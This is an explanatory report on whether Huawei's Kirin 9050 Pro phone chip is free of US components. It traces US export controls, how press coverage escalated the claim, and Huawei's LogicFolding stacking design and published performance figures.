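# Huawei's claim that its Kirin 9050 Pro smartphone chip contains no US-made components

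## Background: the chip, its makers and the US restrictions

The Kirin 9050 Pro is the main processor of the Mate XT 2, a phone with three folding panels that the Chinese electronics company Huawei launched on 7 September 2026. Press reports presented the chip as free of American technology, though some made the claim more strongly than others. On launch day, TechRepublic reported in *Huawei's $3,000 Mate XT2 Takes Aim at Apple's Foldable Plans* (2026) that Huawei described the chip's core components as free of technologies that the United States restricts. A week later, Amir (2026) reported a stronger claim in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*. The claim drew attention because the United States has spent seven years trying to keep Huawei away from advanced chips, and because Huawei had changed how it builds them. In *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced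 Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026), Caixin described the new design, which stacks circuits, as a way round US controls on chipmaking machines.

### How a phone chip comes about

A phone's main processor is a system-on-chip. It combines the central processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU), a unit for AI calculations (NPU) and usually the modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network. Hardly any company makes one from start to finish, so whether a chip counts as free of American components depends a good deal on which of the companies involved one considers.

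A processor's design begins with an instruction set, the fixed list of elementary operations (such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory) that the processor can carry out. Almost every phone uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company. A customer can license one of Arm's finished core designs to use in a chip, or take an architecture licence, which lets it design its own cores to run Arm's instructions. The American chip designer Qualcomm holds an architecture licence, and its quarterly report of mid-2024 describes a court dispute with Arm over which cores that licence covers. Huawei used to rely on finished designs. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Huawei's New SoC Features Processor Cores Designed In-House*, its 2020 flagship chip depended on Arm for both CPU and GPU, while the 2023 successor had Huawei's own GPU and several CPU cores that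 Huawei had developed from Arm's basic designs.

Next, engineers design the circuits by describing the chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this code into logic gates, arranges billions of transistors on a floor plan, routes the wires between them and checks that signals will arrive on time and that a factory can print the result. Nobody lays out a modern processor by hand. The two largest suppliers of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third largest, Siemens EDA, belongs to a German group but grew out of an Oregon company.

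Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the company's chips but owns no factory (Yole Group, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*). Kirin is its line of phone processors. HiSilicon also designs server processors, AI accelerators and chips for network equipment.

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's largest foundry, and SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's largest. The foundry starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds the circuit on it in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material. Other machines measure the result and check for faults. A saw or laser then cuts the finished wafer into small rectangles called dies. American companies are major suppliers of the machines used in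 this process. TechPowerUp's *TSMC to Stop Orders from Huawei in September* (2020) names Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA as having tools in many factories. Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in depositing and etching films, and KLA specialises in inspection.

Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for chip factories, and it cannot sell them to China. A foundry with only DUV machines can still make fine lines by multi-patterning, in which it prints a coarse pattern and then divides the gaps with extra rounds of depositing and etching. Each round costs money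 and adds a chance of error.

The research firm SemiAnalysis studied an earlier Kirin chip in its laboratory. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) inferred from cross-sections that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and then divides the spacing by four, to 32 nm.

Foundries offer their manufacturing in generations, or process nodes, whose names, such as "7 nm" and "5 nm", are labels rather than measurements. SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 both belong to the 7 nm class, and the same study found that the gates of neighbouring transistors are 57 nm apart on both. The narrowest spacing of metal wires on N+3 is 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm on Intel's 18A, a far more advanced process whose name suggests 1.8 nm. Node names are therefore a poor guide for comparing companies, and a single measured distance can also mislead. The relevant nodes for Huawei's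 recent chips are N+2 and N+3, SMIC's second and third generations of 7 nm-class manufacturing.

The bare die from the foundry is then packaged in a housing with wiring that connects it to the phone's circuit board. In many phones, the same package also holds the working memory, stacked on top of the processor. The American firm Micron is one of the three big makers of such memory, along with Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. The memory also makes it unclear what counts as "the chip". TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, described Huawei's previous flagship processor as "fully manufactured in China" in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026). Yet STEEL Team and colleagues found Samsung memory on top of some of these processors and memory from the Chinese maker CXMT on others. Both findings can be right if TechInsights meant only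 the processor and not everything in the package.

The Kirin 9050 Pro goes through one more step before packaging. Huawei spreads the processor's logic over two dies and stacks them, a method it calls LogicFolding. The company compared this to turning a single-storey flat into a duplex and putting in lifts, in a release quoted by Li and Ma (2026) in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*. Signals that used to cross the width of the chip can take a short vertical path, and more transistors fit on the same footprint. Lin (2026), in *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro built on Tau scaling*, notes that the method appeals to a company under export controls because it can raise performance without the newest lithography machines. Lin adds that the factory has to align and bond two layers of working circuits with great precision.

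Finally, the phone's assembler mounts the processor on a board with many other chips, which store data, regulate power, run the Wi-Fi and amplify the radio signal on its way to the antenna. American companies, including Qualcomm, Skyworks and Qorvo, are prominent suppliers of the radio parts. These other chips are not components of the Kirin, but a customer who reads that a new Huawei phone has a chip without US-made components could easily think the claim covers them too.

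### Seven years of restrictions

Before the sanctions, Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's new processes, a position it later lost in stages. STEEL Team and colleagues describe it as the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, one of the first two for the 5 nm process that followed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Anyone sending them an item under US export jurisdiction now needed a licence, and the bureau announced that it would presume against granting one. It based the listing mainly on a federal indictment that accused Huawei of supplying American goods and financial services to Iran without permission (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). The bureau added another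 46 affiliates in August 2019.

This hurt Huawei's purchases from American suppliers but left its chip production largely intact, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made the chips in Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Commerce complained in a May 2020 announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, that Huawei was still designing chips with American software and ordering them from overseas foundries that used American machines. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, granted that Huawei was trying to replace American technology with its own, but called the effort "still dependent on U.S. technologies", which is roughly the question now raised about the Kirin 9050 Pro.

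The department responded by extending its control to chips that foreign foundries made from Huawei's designs on American equipment. Foundries had 120 days to finish work already under way. TSMC accepted no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and told investors that it would ship nothing to the company after 14 September, as Caixin reported in *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Huawei had accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales the year before, making it the foundry's second-largest customer after Apple.

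Huawei could still buy foreign chips designed by other companies until August 2020, when the U.S. Department of Commerce extended its rule to foreign-made chips developed or produced with American software or technology. The department announced the change in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. In December 2020 the U.S. government placed SMIC, Huawei's domestic fallback, on the Entity List. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of American equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced processors, whoever their customers were.

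The main processors in Huawei's leading phones changed accordingly:

| Phone | Year | Main processor | Designer | Foundry and process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 40 Pro | 2020 | Kirin 9000 | HiSilicon | TSMC, N5 |
| Mate 50 Pro | 2022 | Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, 4G version | Qualcomm | TSMC, N4 |
| Mate 60 Pro | 2023 | Kirin 9000s | HiSilicon | SMIC, N+2 |
| Pura 70 Pro | 2024 | Kirin 9010 | HiSilicon | SMIC, N+2 |
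| Mate 70 Pro Plus | 2024 | Kirin 9020 | HiSilicon | SMIC, N+2 |
| Mate 80 Pro Max | 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro | HiSilicon | SMIC, N+3 |

The second row is an exception because the main chip in that Huawei flagship was an American design, supplied with the US government's permission while sanctions were in force. Qualcomm received a licence on 13 November 2020 for a number of products, including some 4G chips, according to a Reuters story carried by ABS-CBN. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told Reuters (2020) that the licence would have a "limited impact" because buyers were moving to 5G. Huawei had to sell the Mate 50 Pro with its 5G functions switched off, as nextpit noted a year later. Huawei had its own chips again by the time the Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's licence on 7 May 2024, a date that Tom's Hardware quotes from a company filing (*Qualcomm doesn't expect any product revenue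 from Huawei beyond 2024*, 2024).

Huawei's Kirin chips returned in the Mate 60 Pro, which went on sale in the last days of August 2023. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no information about its processor. TechInsights opened the phone and found the Kirin 9000s, a 7 nm-class chip from SMIC, as Reuters reported in *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). SMIC had made the chip without EUV lithography. In its summary, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process*, TechInsights called the process the most advanced it had identified in commercial use at a Chinese foundry for a complete system-on-chip. The process was a large step forward for China, but it was less advanced than the TSMC 5 nm process used for Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020.

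Progress after that was slow. Reports during 2024 suggested that Huawei would move to 5 nm that year. But when TechInsights examined the Mate 70 Pro Plus in December, it found the same 7 nm technology as in the Mate 60 Pro, and Fortune (2024) took this as a sign that Huawei's advances were slowing. The next real change in manufacturing came with the Kirin 9030 generation in late 2025. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights identified a further shrink of the 7 nm-class process, again without EUV, and used it to gauge how close SMIC had come to a true 5 nm equivalent.

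Huawei also became less secretive about its chips. At the launch of the Mate XTs in September 2025, Richard Yu, who heads its consumer business, said on stage that the phone ran on a Kirin 9020. According to Cheng (2025), in *Huawei launches new tri-fold smartphone*, this was the first time in four years that the company had publicly disclosed the model of its processor. The 9020 was nearly a year old. According to Li and Ma, the Kirin 9050 Pro was the first brand-new Kirin that Huawei had presented at a flagship launch since the Mate 40 in 2020, and this time the company went through the processor block by block and put its own name on the CPU, GPU, NPU and modem.

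## What Huawei said and how it was reported

### The launch speech and the press releases

Richard Yu presented the Kirin 9050 Pro in Guangzhou on the afternoon of 7 September. No full transcript appears to be public, so the wording here comes from reporters who covered the speech. In *首款完整“韬定律”芯片落地，余承东现场称“史上最强”*, Li Na (李娜, 2026) of the financial news service Yicai reported that Yu called the chip the strongest Kirin ever, then switched to English and summed it up as "super fast, super intelligent, super cool". In *余承东发布会现场再飙英文介绍史上最强麒麟处理器9050 Pro，连喊3个Super* (2026), the technology site Kuai Keji (快科技) noted loud cheering at this point and Yu's remark that it had been a long time since the last launch abroad.

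Yu credited Huawei with the chip's design. According to *华为Mate XT2亮出全自研核心芯片，日媒称已摆脱美国限制* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he said that the chip combined Huawei's own Lingxi CPU, Maleoon GPU and Da Vinci NPU with its Balong modem. This does not establish where the chip comes from, because a company can truthfully say that it designed a CPU even if the CPU runs Arm's instruction set and another firm manufactures it on imported machines.

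The first reports from the launch don't mention American parts. Li Na's, Kuai Keji's and Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) all appeared within forty minutes of one another. Although a hurried reporter can miss a line, a Chinese state news agency like Xinhua would hardly have left out an announcement by Yu that Huawei had rid its best chip of American components. Xinhua's report covered research spending and market share instead. A longer Global Times article by Li, Ma and Chu Daye, published later that evening, discusses dependence on foreigners, but it attributes the point to outside analysts, who told the paper that Huawei's approach reduces reliance on "a single technological path that could be vulnerable to external restrictions".

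Huawei's written statements are just as careful. Its launch release leads with the phone being the first to carry a LogicFolding chip. Media OutReach Newswire carried the release as *HUAWEI Mate XT 2* (2026), and PR Newswire carried it a day later as Huawei's *Extraordinary in Hand, Effortless in Control* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei launches Mate XT 2 as the first smartphone* (2026) condensed the news into two short paragraphs and did not mention supply.

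Three weeks later Huawei mentioned the sanctions in a second release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei releases world’s slimmest and largest foldable smartphone* (2026). It credited the chip to HiSilicon's engineers and said that, "faced with external restrictions", it had needed an alternative to shrinking transistors sooner than expected. It also argued that shoppers do not care whether a chip is made at 7, 5 or 2 nm. That may be true, but the argument also suits a company that would rather not discuss its manufacturing process.

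Yu came closest to discussing factories two days before the launch of the Mate 90 on 1 October, when he told reporters that "advanced semiconductor capacity remains very limited in China," according to *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). The complaint would make little sense unless Huawei got its advanced chips from Chinese factories. At a media session in Shanghai on 13 October, Xu Songyu, head of product management for phone chips in Huawei's semiconductor business, said that the company had brought the Kirin 9050 series into mass production with the support of China's semiconductor industry. Huawei also showed a detailed diagram of the chip's architecture for the first time at the session, as Phoenix reported in *麒麟归来三年，华为终端发货破亿* (2026).

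Huawei has not said which company makes the chip, but it has disclosed more than it did for the first Mate XT. For that phone, TechInsights could only report in *Huawei News* which chip it expected to find.

### How the wording grew

The idea that the new chip was free of something American seems to have entered the coverage through Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of a Japanese business newspaper. According to Phoenix's Chinese version, Nikkei Asia called the Mate XT 2 Huawei's first tri-fold phone with a core chip "free of US supply restrictions" because Huawei had developed the CPU, GPU, NPU and modem itself. But designing a chip in-house does not guarantee its supply. Huawei's HiSilicon also designed the Kirin 9000, and Huawei lost its supply of that chip in 2020 because the foundry had to stop making it.

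TechRepublic reported the same day that, according to Huawei, the chip's core components contained no US-restricted technology. Nikkei Asia had written "core chip", meaning the phone's main processor, whereas TechRepublic's "core components" are parts of that processor. TechRepublic also attributed to Huawei what had been Nikkei Asia's own judgement, and quoted nobody to support the attribution. Its only quotation from Yu, a boast about strong CPUs, GPUs and NPUs, is credited to Nikkei Asia, so the description may well have come from there too.

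By 15 September the claim had lost both of its qualifiers, "core" and "restricted". Amir's headline for TechRadar attributed to Huawei the claim that the chip is "entirely free of any US-made components". The next day the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (24 Канал), in *Huawei випустила процесор Kirin без компонентів зі США* (2026), cited TechRadar and reported that, according to Huawei, the chip has not a single component from the United States. The only remark it quotes from Yu, that this is the most powerful Kirin in the company's history, does not address where the components come from. In Brazil, Bertonzin (2026), in *Huawei desafia os EUA com novo chip top para celular*, attributed an even broader claim to Huawei, that the chip contains no American technology.

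Both later articles also questioned the claim. 24 Kanal said it was unclear how accurate Huawei's claims are, and Bertonzin warned that a chip designed without American technology may still be made with foreign equipment. Other outlets reported a weaker claim. The Next Web's *Huawei launches Mate XT 2 tri-fold two days before Apple’s foldable iPhone* used the phrase "domestically designed silicon", which is about as much as Yu's presentation supports.

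Huawei and its executives do not appear to have said, in any known speech, release or quoted remark, that the Kirin 9050 Pro contains no US-made components. Someone at the company may have said so in a briefing or on a slide that nobody transcribed. Until evidence of that turns up, the statement is best treated as the press's wording of a narrower claim.

Phoenix reported in its headline that Japanese media considered the phone free of US restrictions, but its article, published within a day of the launch, explained that Nikkei Asia's phrase mainly concerns the design and architecture of the core chip. Huawei did not disclose the suppliers of all the Mate XT 2's parts at the launch, so nobody could yet say that the whole phone contained no American ones.

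### Five readings of the claim

The press wordings differ in meaning as well as strength. Taken literally, "no US-made components" describes only where the parts were made. Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000 could have been described this way because TSMC made it in Taiwan, yet US rules still cut off its supply. The description might even fit the Qualcomm Snapdragon in Huawei's Mate 50 Pro, which TSMC also made, although the chip was an American design that Huawei could buy because Washington had licensed the sale.

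It therefore helps to separate five things that a reader might take the claim to mean, each with an example of what would refute it:

| Reading | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| No American part in the chip | A laboratory opens the package and finds Micron memory on top of the processor. |
| No American-designed block in it | A licence agreement shows that Synopsys designed the circuit linking the processor to its memory. |
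| No American supplier able to stop it | An American firm withholds spare parts or software, and production halts. |
| No American machine or software used to make it | A factory record places an Applied Materials or Lam Research machine on the production line. |
| No American part in the whole phone | A teardown finds a radio amplifier from Skyworks or Qorvo on the circuit board. |

The claim can be true on one reading and false on another. For example, a Chinese foundry might have bought American etching machines before the controls of October 2022 and since learnt to maintain them alone. Its chips would fail the test about machines, but no American supplier could stop their production. Similarly, all the silicon in the package might be Chinese while the engineers still need a licence from Cadence to finish the next design. The chip would then have no American part, but an American company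 could block its successors.

Yu's presentation is most relevant to the reading about American-designed blocks, but it covers only part of the chip. Huawei's official explainer of 10 November, which Phoenix summarised in *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026), divides the Kirin 9050 series into eight core units. The CPU, GPU, NPU and modem handle computing, graphics, AI and communications. The other four units handle imaging, audio and video, display, and security, and any of them could contain circuits licensed from another company. Huawei may well have designed these too, but the four brand names from the launch do not establish that.

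Nikkei Asia's wording fits the interpretation that the claim is about suppliers, the issue that has mattered most to Huawei's business since 2020. Amir's headline, taken literally, covers only the parts in the chip. A casual reader will probably think it also covers the machines and software used to produce the chip, where the claim is most open to challenge.

### What Huawei's word can establish

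Huawei knows more than anyone else about the design of its own processor. It is also unlikely to make up a CPU or GPU that doesn't exist, because outside laboratories photograph its chips and Arm knows what it has licensed. But "self-developed" can cover cores that began as Arm designs, as in the 2023 Kirin.

Huawei knows less about suppliers further down the chain. It must know which foundry makes its wafers and probably knows a good deal about the machines there, but it may not know the origin of every valve, pump and chemical the foundry uses. Huawei could therefore sincerely say that the chip was made without American parts, equipment or materials and still be wrong.

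Huawei had good reasons to make the claim in September. It was launching a 19,999 yuan phone two days before an Apple event where reporters expected the first folding iPhone, and having its own processor helped set the phone apart. Buyers of Huawei's other chips and equipment also want to know that the US government cannot interrupt deliveries. The claim is useful to Huawei with all of these customers, which is a reason to discount it a little.

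The reasons for keeping quiet are at least as strong. *麒麟9050Pro正式发布，意味着什么？*, a 2026 post by the blogger 前HR随笔, argues that Huawei left the previous three Kirin generations out of its launch presentations because fully disclosing their technology and suppliers could have prompted the United States to target those suppliers. This is plausible, because the United States restricts exports to Huawei's partners as well as to Huawei, and a foundry that makes Huawei's chips on American equipment without a licence has good reason not to disclose it.

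The blogger also argues that because Huawei now dares to present the chip in public, the whole chain must be under Chinese control, from design and wafer production to bonding, materials and equipment. This doesn't follow, because Huawei talked about the blocks it designed itself, which exposes no supplier. It still has not named the foundry or the makers of the machines and materials. If silence about the older chips was a sign that suppliers were at risk, silence about how this one is made should be a sign of the same thing.

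Huawei may also have been more open this time because it had little left to hide. SMIC's role in the earlier Kirin chips was public knowledge, and the foundry was already on the Entity List.

Yu's remark about limited capacity is more credible than the boasts because it is an awkward admission for the head of a phone business to make just before a launch, although it also provides an excuse if the phones sell out. Xu was similarly frank in October, saying that the design tools and methods for stacked chips still pose a challenge, as do differences in manufacturing between the layers. Phoenix's report on that session does not say whose tools Huawei currently uses.

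Huawei made a similar claim in 2019, when it declared its phones America-free, according to Amir's subtitle. 24 Kanal reports that journalists and independent researchers soon found this was false.

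## Huawei's papers on the chip and independent speed tests

By the launch, Huawei had published far more about the chip's design than Yu told his audience in Guangzhou. He Tingbo, who runs the company's semiconductor business, presented the design at a circuits conference in Shanghai on 25 May 2026. The same day, she posted a paper about it on ChinaXiv, a site where the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosts research before peer review. She revised the paper in July and posted a second one, about heat, on 4 September. In both papers she calls the chip "Kirin 2026".

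The papers explain how Huawei could improve its chips without EUV machines, which is why they matter to the claim about American components. But He Tingbo thanks Huawei's "foundry, equipment, EDA, and system partners" without naming them.

### Delay as the measure of progress

For sixty years chipmakers improved their products mainly by shrinking transistors. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He Tingbo (2026) argues that shrinking them was only ever a way to save time, because smaller transistors switch faster and signals travel shorter distances between them. She therefore wants to measure progress by delay, which engineers write as τ (tau). A company that can shorten delays in other ways can keep improving its chips without smaller transistors, which is what Huawei needed after it lost access to the leading foundries. She told the conference that "geometric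 scaling plateaued for us six years ago," according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

In the simplest case, τ is the time a signal takes to get through a wire. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the wire's resistance by its capacitance (τ = RC). To send a 1, a circuit raises the wire's voltage by moving charge into it. The capacitance is the amount of charge the wire takes up per volt, and the resistance limits how quickly the charge can flow. Doubling a wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, so the delay becomes about four times as long.

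For example, if a wire has a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, multiplying the two gives a delay of 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A wire half as long has 500 ohms and 0.1 picofarads, which gives 50 picoseconds, a quarter of the original delay. That reduction of 150 picoseconds is large for a processor, since a core running at 3.1 GHz has only about 320 picoseconds for each step of its work.

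Engineers usually break up a long wire with buffers, small circuits that refresh the signal, and the delay then grows roughly in proportion to the wire's length. Halving a buffered wire cuts the delay by about half, compared with three quarters for an unbuffered one. Shortening the wires also lets designers remove many of the buffers, which saves space and power. According to Phoenix's report on the September paper, Huawei cut the number of buffers for the clock signal, which synchronizes the circuits, from about 43,600 to 19,000 in one block of the new Kirin.

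He Tingbo extends the idea well beyond wires. Her Tau scaling law assigns a delay to each of four levels (transistor, circuit, chip and whole system), covering everything from picoseconds to seconds. Each generation of products should then divide the previous generation's delay by a factor α:

τ(next generation) = τ(this generation) / α

She puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving cars and up to 10 for AI computing. In May she attributed these values to production experience, but in July she presented them as expectations for the next ten years. *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the revised paper, lists this change among several corrections.

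That correction was needed, at least for phones. According to He Tingbo's table, the top speed of Kirin's CPU rose from 2.6 GHz in 2023 to 2.65, 2.75 and now 3.1 GHz. These are yearly factors of 1.02, 1.04 and 1.13, and her plan to reach 4 GHz in 2029 requires about 1.09 a year. Nobody can check whether α holds for the whole phone rather than just the clock, because she gives the total delay only as an unspecified function of the four levels.

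Several outsiders have objected to the word "law". Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights wrote that there is "little new here" (*Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, 2026). Tian Feng, a Chinese technology analyst who is sympathetic to the papers, told Shanghai Securities News (2026) that some commentators in China considered it a real problem and real engineering, but not yet a new law. That seems about right, because it predicts little as a law, although Huawei did build something with it.

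### How LogicFolding works

A processor works in steps timed by its clock. At each tick, small storage circuits called flip-flops release their bits, which pass through a series of logic gates and must reach the next flip-flops before the following tick. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, limits the clock's speed. On a flat chip, the gates along a critical path may lie far apart, and much of the delay comes from the wires between them.

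LogicFolding shortens those wires by dividing the gates between the two stacked dies. AMD already sells stacked processors, with extra cache (fast memory close to the cores) on a separate die. Such designs usually put each block entirely on one die, whereas Huawei splits blocks between the two. Geekerwan, a Chinese review channel, had a laboratory cut the chip open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that most of the fastest core's calculating circuits are on the top die, and that its caches lie directly beneath the circuits that fetch and store data.

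The closer together the vertical connections are, the more finely designers can split a block. He Tingbo expresses this as a "gear ratio", the spacing of these connections divided by the spacing of the wires in a die's top metal layer. At a high ratio, the connections are too sparse for designers to move anything smaller than whole blocks between dies. Below about 3, as Phoenix explains, they can divide much smaller units, and at 1 the second die behaves almost like another layer of wiring. The new Kirin's connections are 1.5 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) apart and its top wires about 0.72 µm apart, a ratio of 2.1.

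Huawei's partners make these connections by hybrid bonding. The foundry makes two wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring. Each wafer has a very flat insulating surface with tiny copper pads set into it. A machine turns one wafer over, aligns it with the other to within 0.5 µm and presses them together. The insulating surfaces stick, and heat then makes the facing copper pads expand and fuse, without solder. Through-silicon vias, which are vertical channels in the silicon of the lower die, bring in power and outside signals.

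Building a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first could in theory give even finer connections, but He Tingbo rejects this for now because the heat needed for the second layer can damage the first. Export controls give bonding finished wafers another advantage. In techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, B.W. Yang of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University says that Chinese companies can buy machines for joining whole wafers more easily than machines for placing single dies on a wafer, which are under strict export controls.

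The chip has around 50 million vertical connections, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). A square grid with 1.5 µm spacing has about 444,000 points per square millimetre, so 50 million connections would fill some 110 mm², roughly the area of a large phone processor. So Huawei seems to have put a connection at nearly every point of the grid. Only 10–15% of them, or at least 5 million, carry signals. The others presumably supply power or help hold the dies together. Huawei has already made test chips of the next Kirin with 1 µm spacing and more than 100 million connections, and it wants to reach 0.72 µm, a gear ratio of 1, within three years.

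Every vertical connection adds some resistance and capacitance, and the channels through the silicon take up space that transistors could use. Folding a circuit helps only if the shorter wires save more delay than the connections add. This is one reason Huawei folded only selected critical paths in this first version, which He Tingbo calls "deliberately conservative". Huawei also has to account for differences between the two wafers, which may come from different production batches or even different process nodes. If one die's transistors are slightly slower than the other's, signals that cross between the dies can arrive at the wrong time.

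Her paper gives a yield of nearly 100% "with smart redundancy". In context, this refers to the bonding and vertical channels, where spare connections can replace faulty ones. She does not disclose what share of finished chips work.

### Huawei's figures and what they compare

Signals arrive sooner over shorter wires, so a designer can either run the clock faster at the same voltage or keep the same clock speed and lower the voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, but the shorter wire delay leaves time for this. Switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so lowering the voltage by 10% reduces it by 19% with capacitance and frequency unchanged.

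Huawei's main figures mix these two uses and don't all have the same baseline:

| Measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 155 to 238 million (+53.5%) | Kirin 9030 Pro |
| Top CPU clock speed, at 1.1 V | 2.75 to 3.1 GHz (+13%) | Kirin 9030 Pro |
| CPU performance core, power at equal performance | −41% | Kirin 9030 Pro |
| GPU, power at 61 frames per second | −58% | previous generation |
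| NPU, power at 29 trillion operations per second | −66% | previous generation |
| Overall performance of the phone | +42% | Mate XTs, with the Kirin 9020 |

#### Density

Huawei usually rounds the density gain to 55%, but TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* gives the more accurate 53.5%. Both figures rely on calculated densities rather than transistor counts. He Tingbo divides 2 by the product of the distance between gates and the height of a standard cell, the basic building block of a layout. This gives the density of an area completely filled with standard cells, but she notes that they fill only 68% of the area in Kirin chips. Notebookcheck reported an earlier outside estimate of about 125 million transistors per mm² for the Kirin 9030, while Huawei's figure for the Pro version is 155 million.

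A bigger problem is that Huawei divides the transistor count by the chip's footprint, although the chip now has two layers of silicon. If both dies are the same size, 238 million transistors per mm² of footprint means about 119 million per mm² of silicon, fewer than before. SemiAnalysis raised this objection. According to techsoda, it gave the example of AMD's stacked MI450X processor, which would reach 460 million per mm² by Huawei's method, well above Huawei's target for 2031. The footprint figure is useful for fitting the chip into a phone. Several Chinese reports used it to compare Huawei's foundry with TSMC's first 3 nm process, but it does not show that the foundry has caught up.

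#### Power

The meaning of the 41% figure also changed between versions. He Tingbo called it a 41% gain in power efficiency in May and a 41% cut in power at equal performance in July. The July claim is much stronger, because a 41% cut in power for the same work is a 69% gain in efficiency. The July version is the better one to use because that paper also gives test conditions.

To match the Kirin 9030 Pro, the new core ran at 0.9 V instead of 1.1 V and, according to Li Jia (李佳, 2026) of the financial news site Wallstreetcn, at a 9% lower frequency. The lower voltage reduces power to 67% of the old level, and the lower frequency reduces it to 61%. Huawei measured 59%. If the July and September papers describe the same test, the smaller capacitance of the shorter wires directly explains only a few per cent of the power saving. The shorter wires helped mainly by making the core fast enough to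 run at the lower voltage.

The NPU's 66% power reduction has a different explanation. At equal output, its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 V and its frequency fell by 63%. If Huawei had only folded the old NPU, these changes would have cut power by about 85%, but the NPU would have done far less work. To match the old output at 37% of the frequency, it needed about 2.7 times as many circuits working in parallel. Tian Feng confirms that Huawei redesigned the NPU, replacing one large and two small cores with four large ones.

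The new NPU must therefore take up much more silicon. Huawei reports that its power per unit of area fell by 73%, a larger drop than in its total power. This implies that its footprint is about a quarter larger, and it now spans two layers. The old and new versions are very different hardware. Folding made room for the larger NPU, but a company with access to cheap, dense silicon could build a wide, slow NPU without folding.

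CPU cores benefit less from this approach because many of their tasks consist of steps that each need the result of the one before, so adding circuits doesn't help much.

Some of the speed gain comes from a technique separate from folding, which adjusts the timing of the clock signal after manufacture. He Tingbo credits it with more than 5% of the chip's performance. Folding did raise the operating frequency of the chip's built-in memory by over 40%. This is plausible, as she told the conference that wires and communication cause more than 70% of the delay in a modern one-megabit memory array.

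#### Speed

The 42% figure is the least useful for judging the design. TechNode reports that Huawei was comparing the new folding phone with the Mate XTs, which has a Kirin 9020, so the figure includes the progress Huawei had already made with the 9030 generation, before LogicFolding. It also covers the whole device, not just the processor. Huawei also claimed 24% more single-core and 52% more multi-core performance than "the previous generation", but didn't specify which chip it meant.

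The power savings are considerably smaller for the phone as a whole than for the chip. Huawei expects the chip, its HarmonyOS 7 operating system and other software together to extend battery life by 36 minutes. The screen and radio also use a lot of power, and LogicFolding doesn't reduce it.

### The heat problem

Engineers who heard about LogicFolding in May worried most about heat. Fitting 53.5% more transistors into the same area produces 53.5% more heat per square millimetre if each transistor uses as much power as before. The heat from one die also has to pass through the other to escape. A hot chip has to slow down, and it may wear out sooner. Caixin Global (2026) pointed to Intel's Lakefield, an earlier stacked processor that failed because of heat and low yields.

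He Tingbo answered in the September paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), by comparing a chip to an office worker who uses more energy on the commute than at the desk. Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it, so a chip with shorter routes produces less heat. According to press accounts of the paper, including TrendForce's, moving data takes up over 80% of the energy used in a module of a phone processor. In the May paper, she gave the same percentage for large AI clusters, where data travels between machines, so the figure may not apply to a phone.

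Her other answer is that Huawei avoided folding the circuits that use the most power and kept hot blocks from lying next to or on top of one another. This layout limits hotspots, which can damage a chip even when its total heat is acceptable, but it also restricts how much of the chip Huawei can fold.

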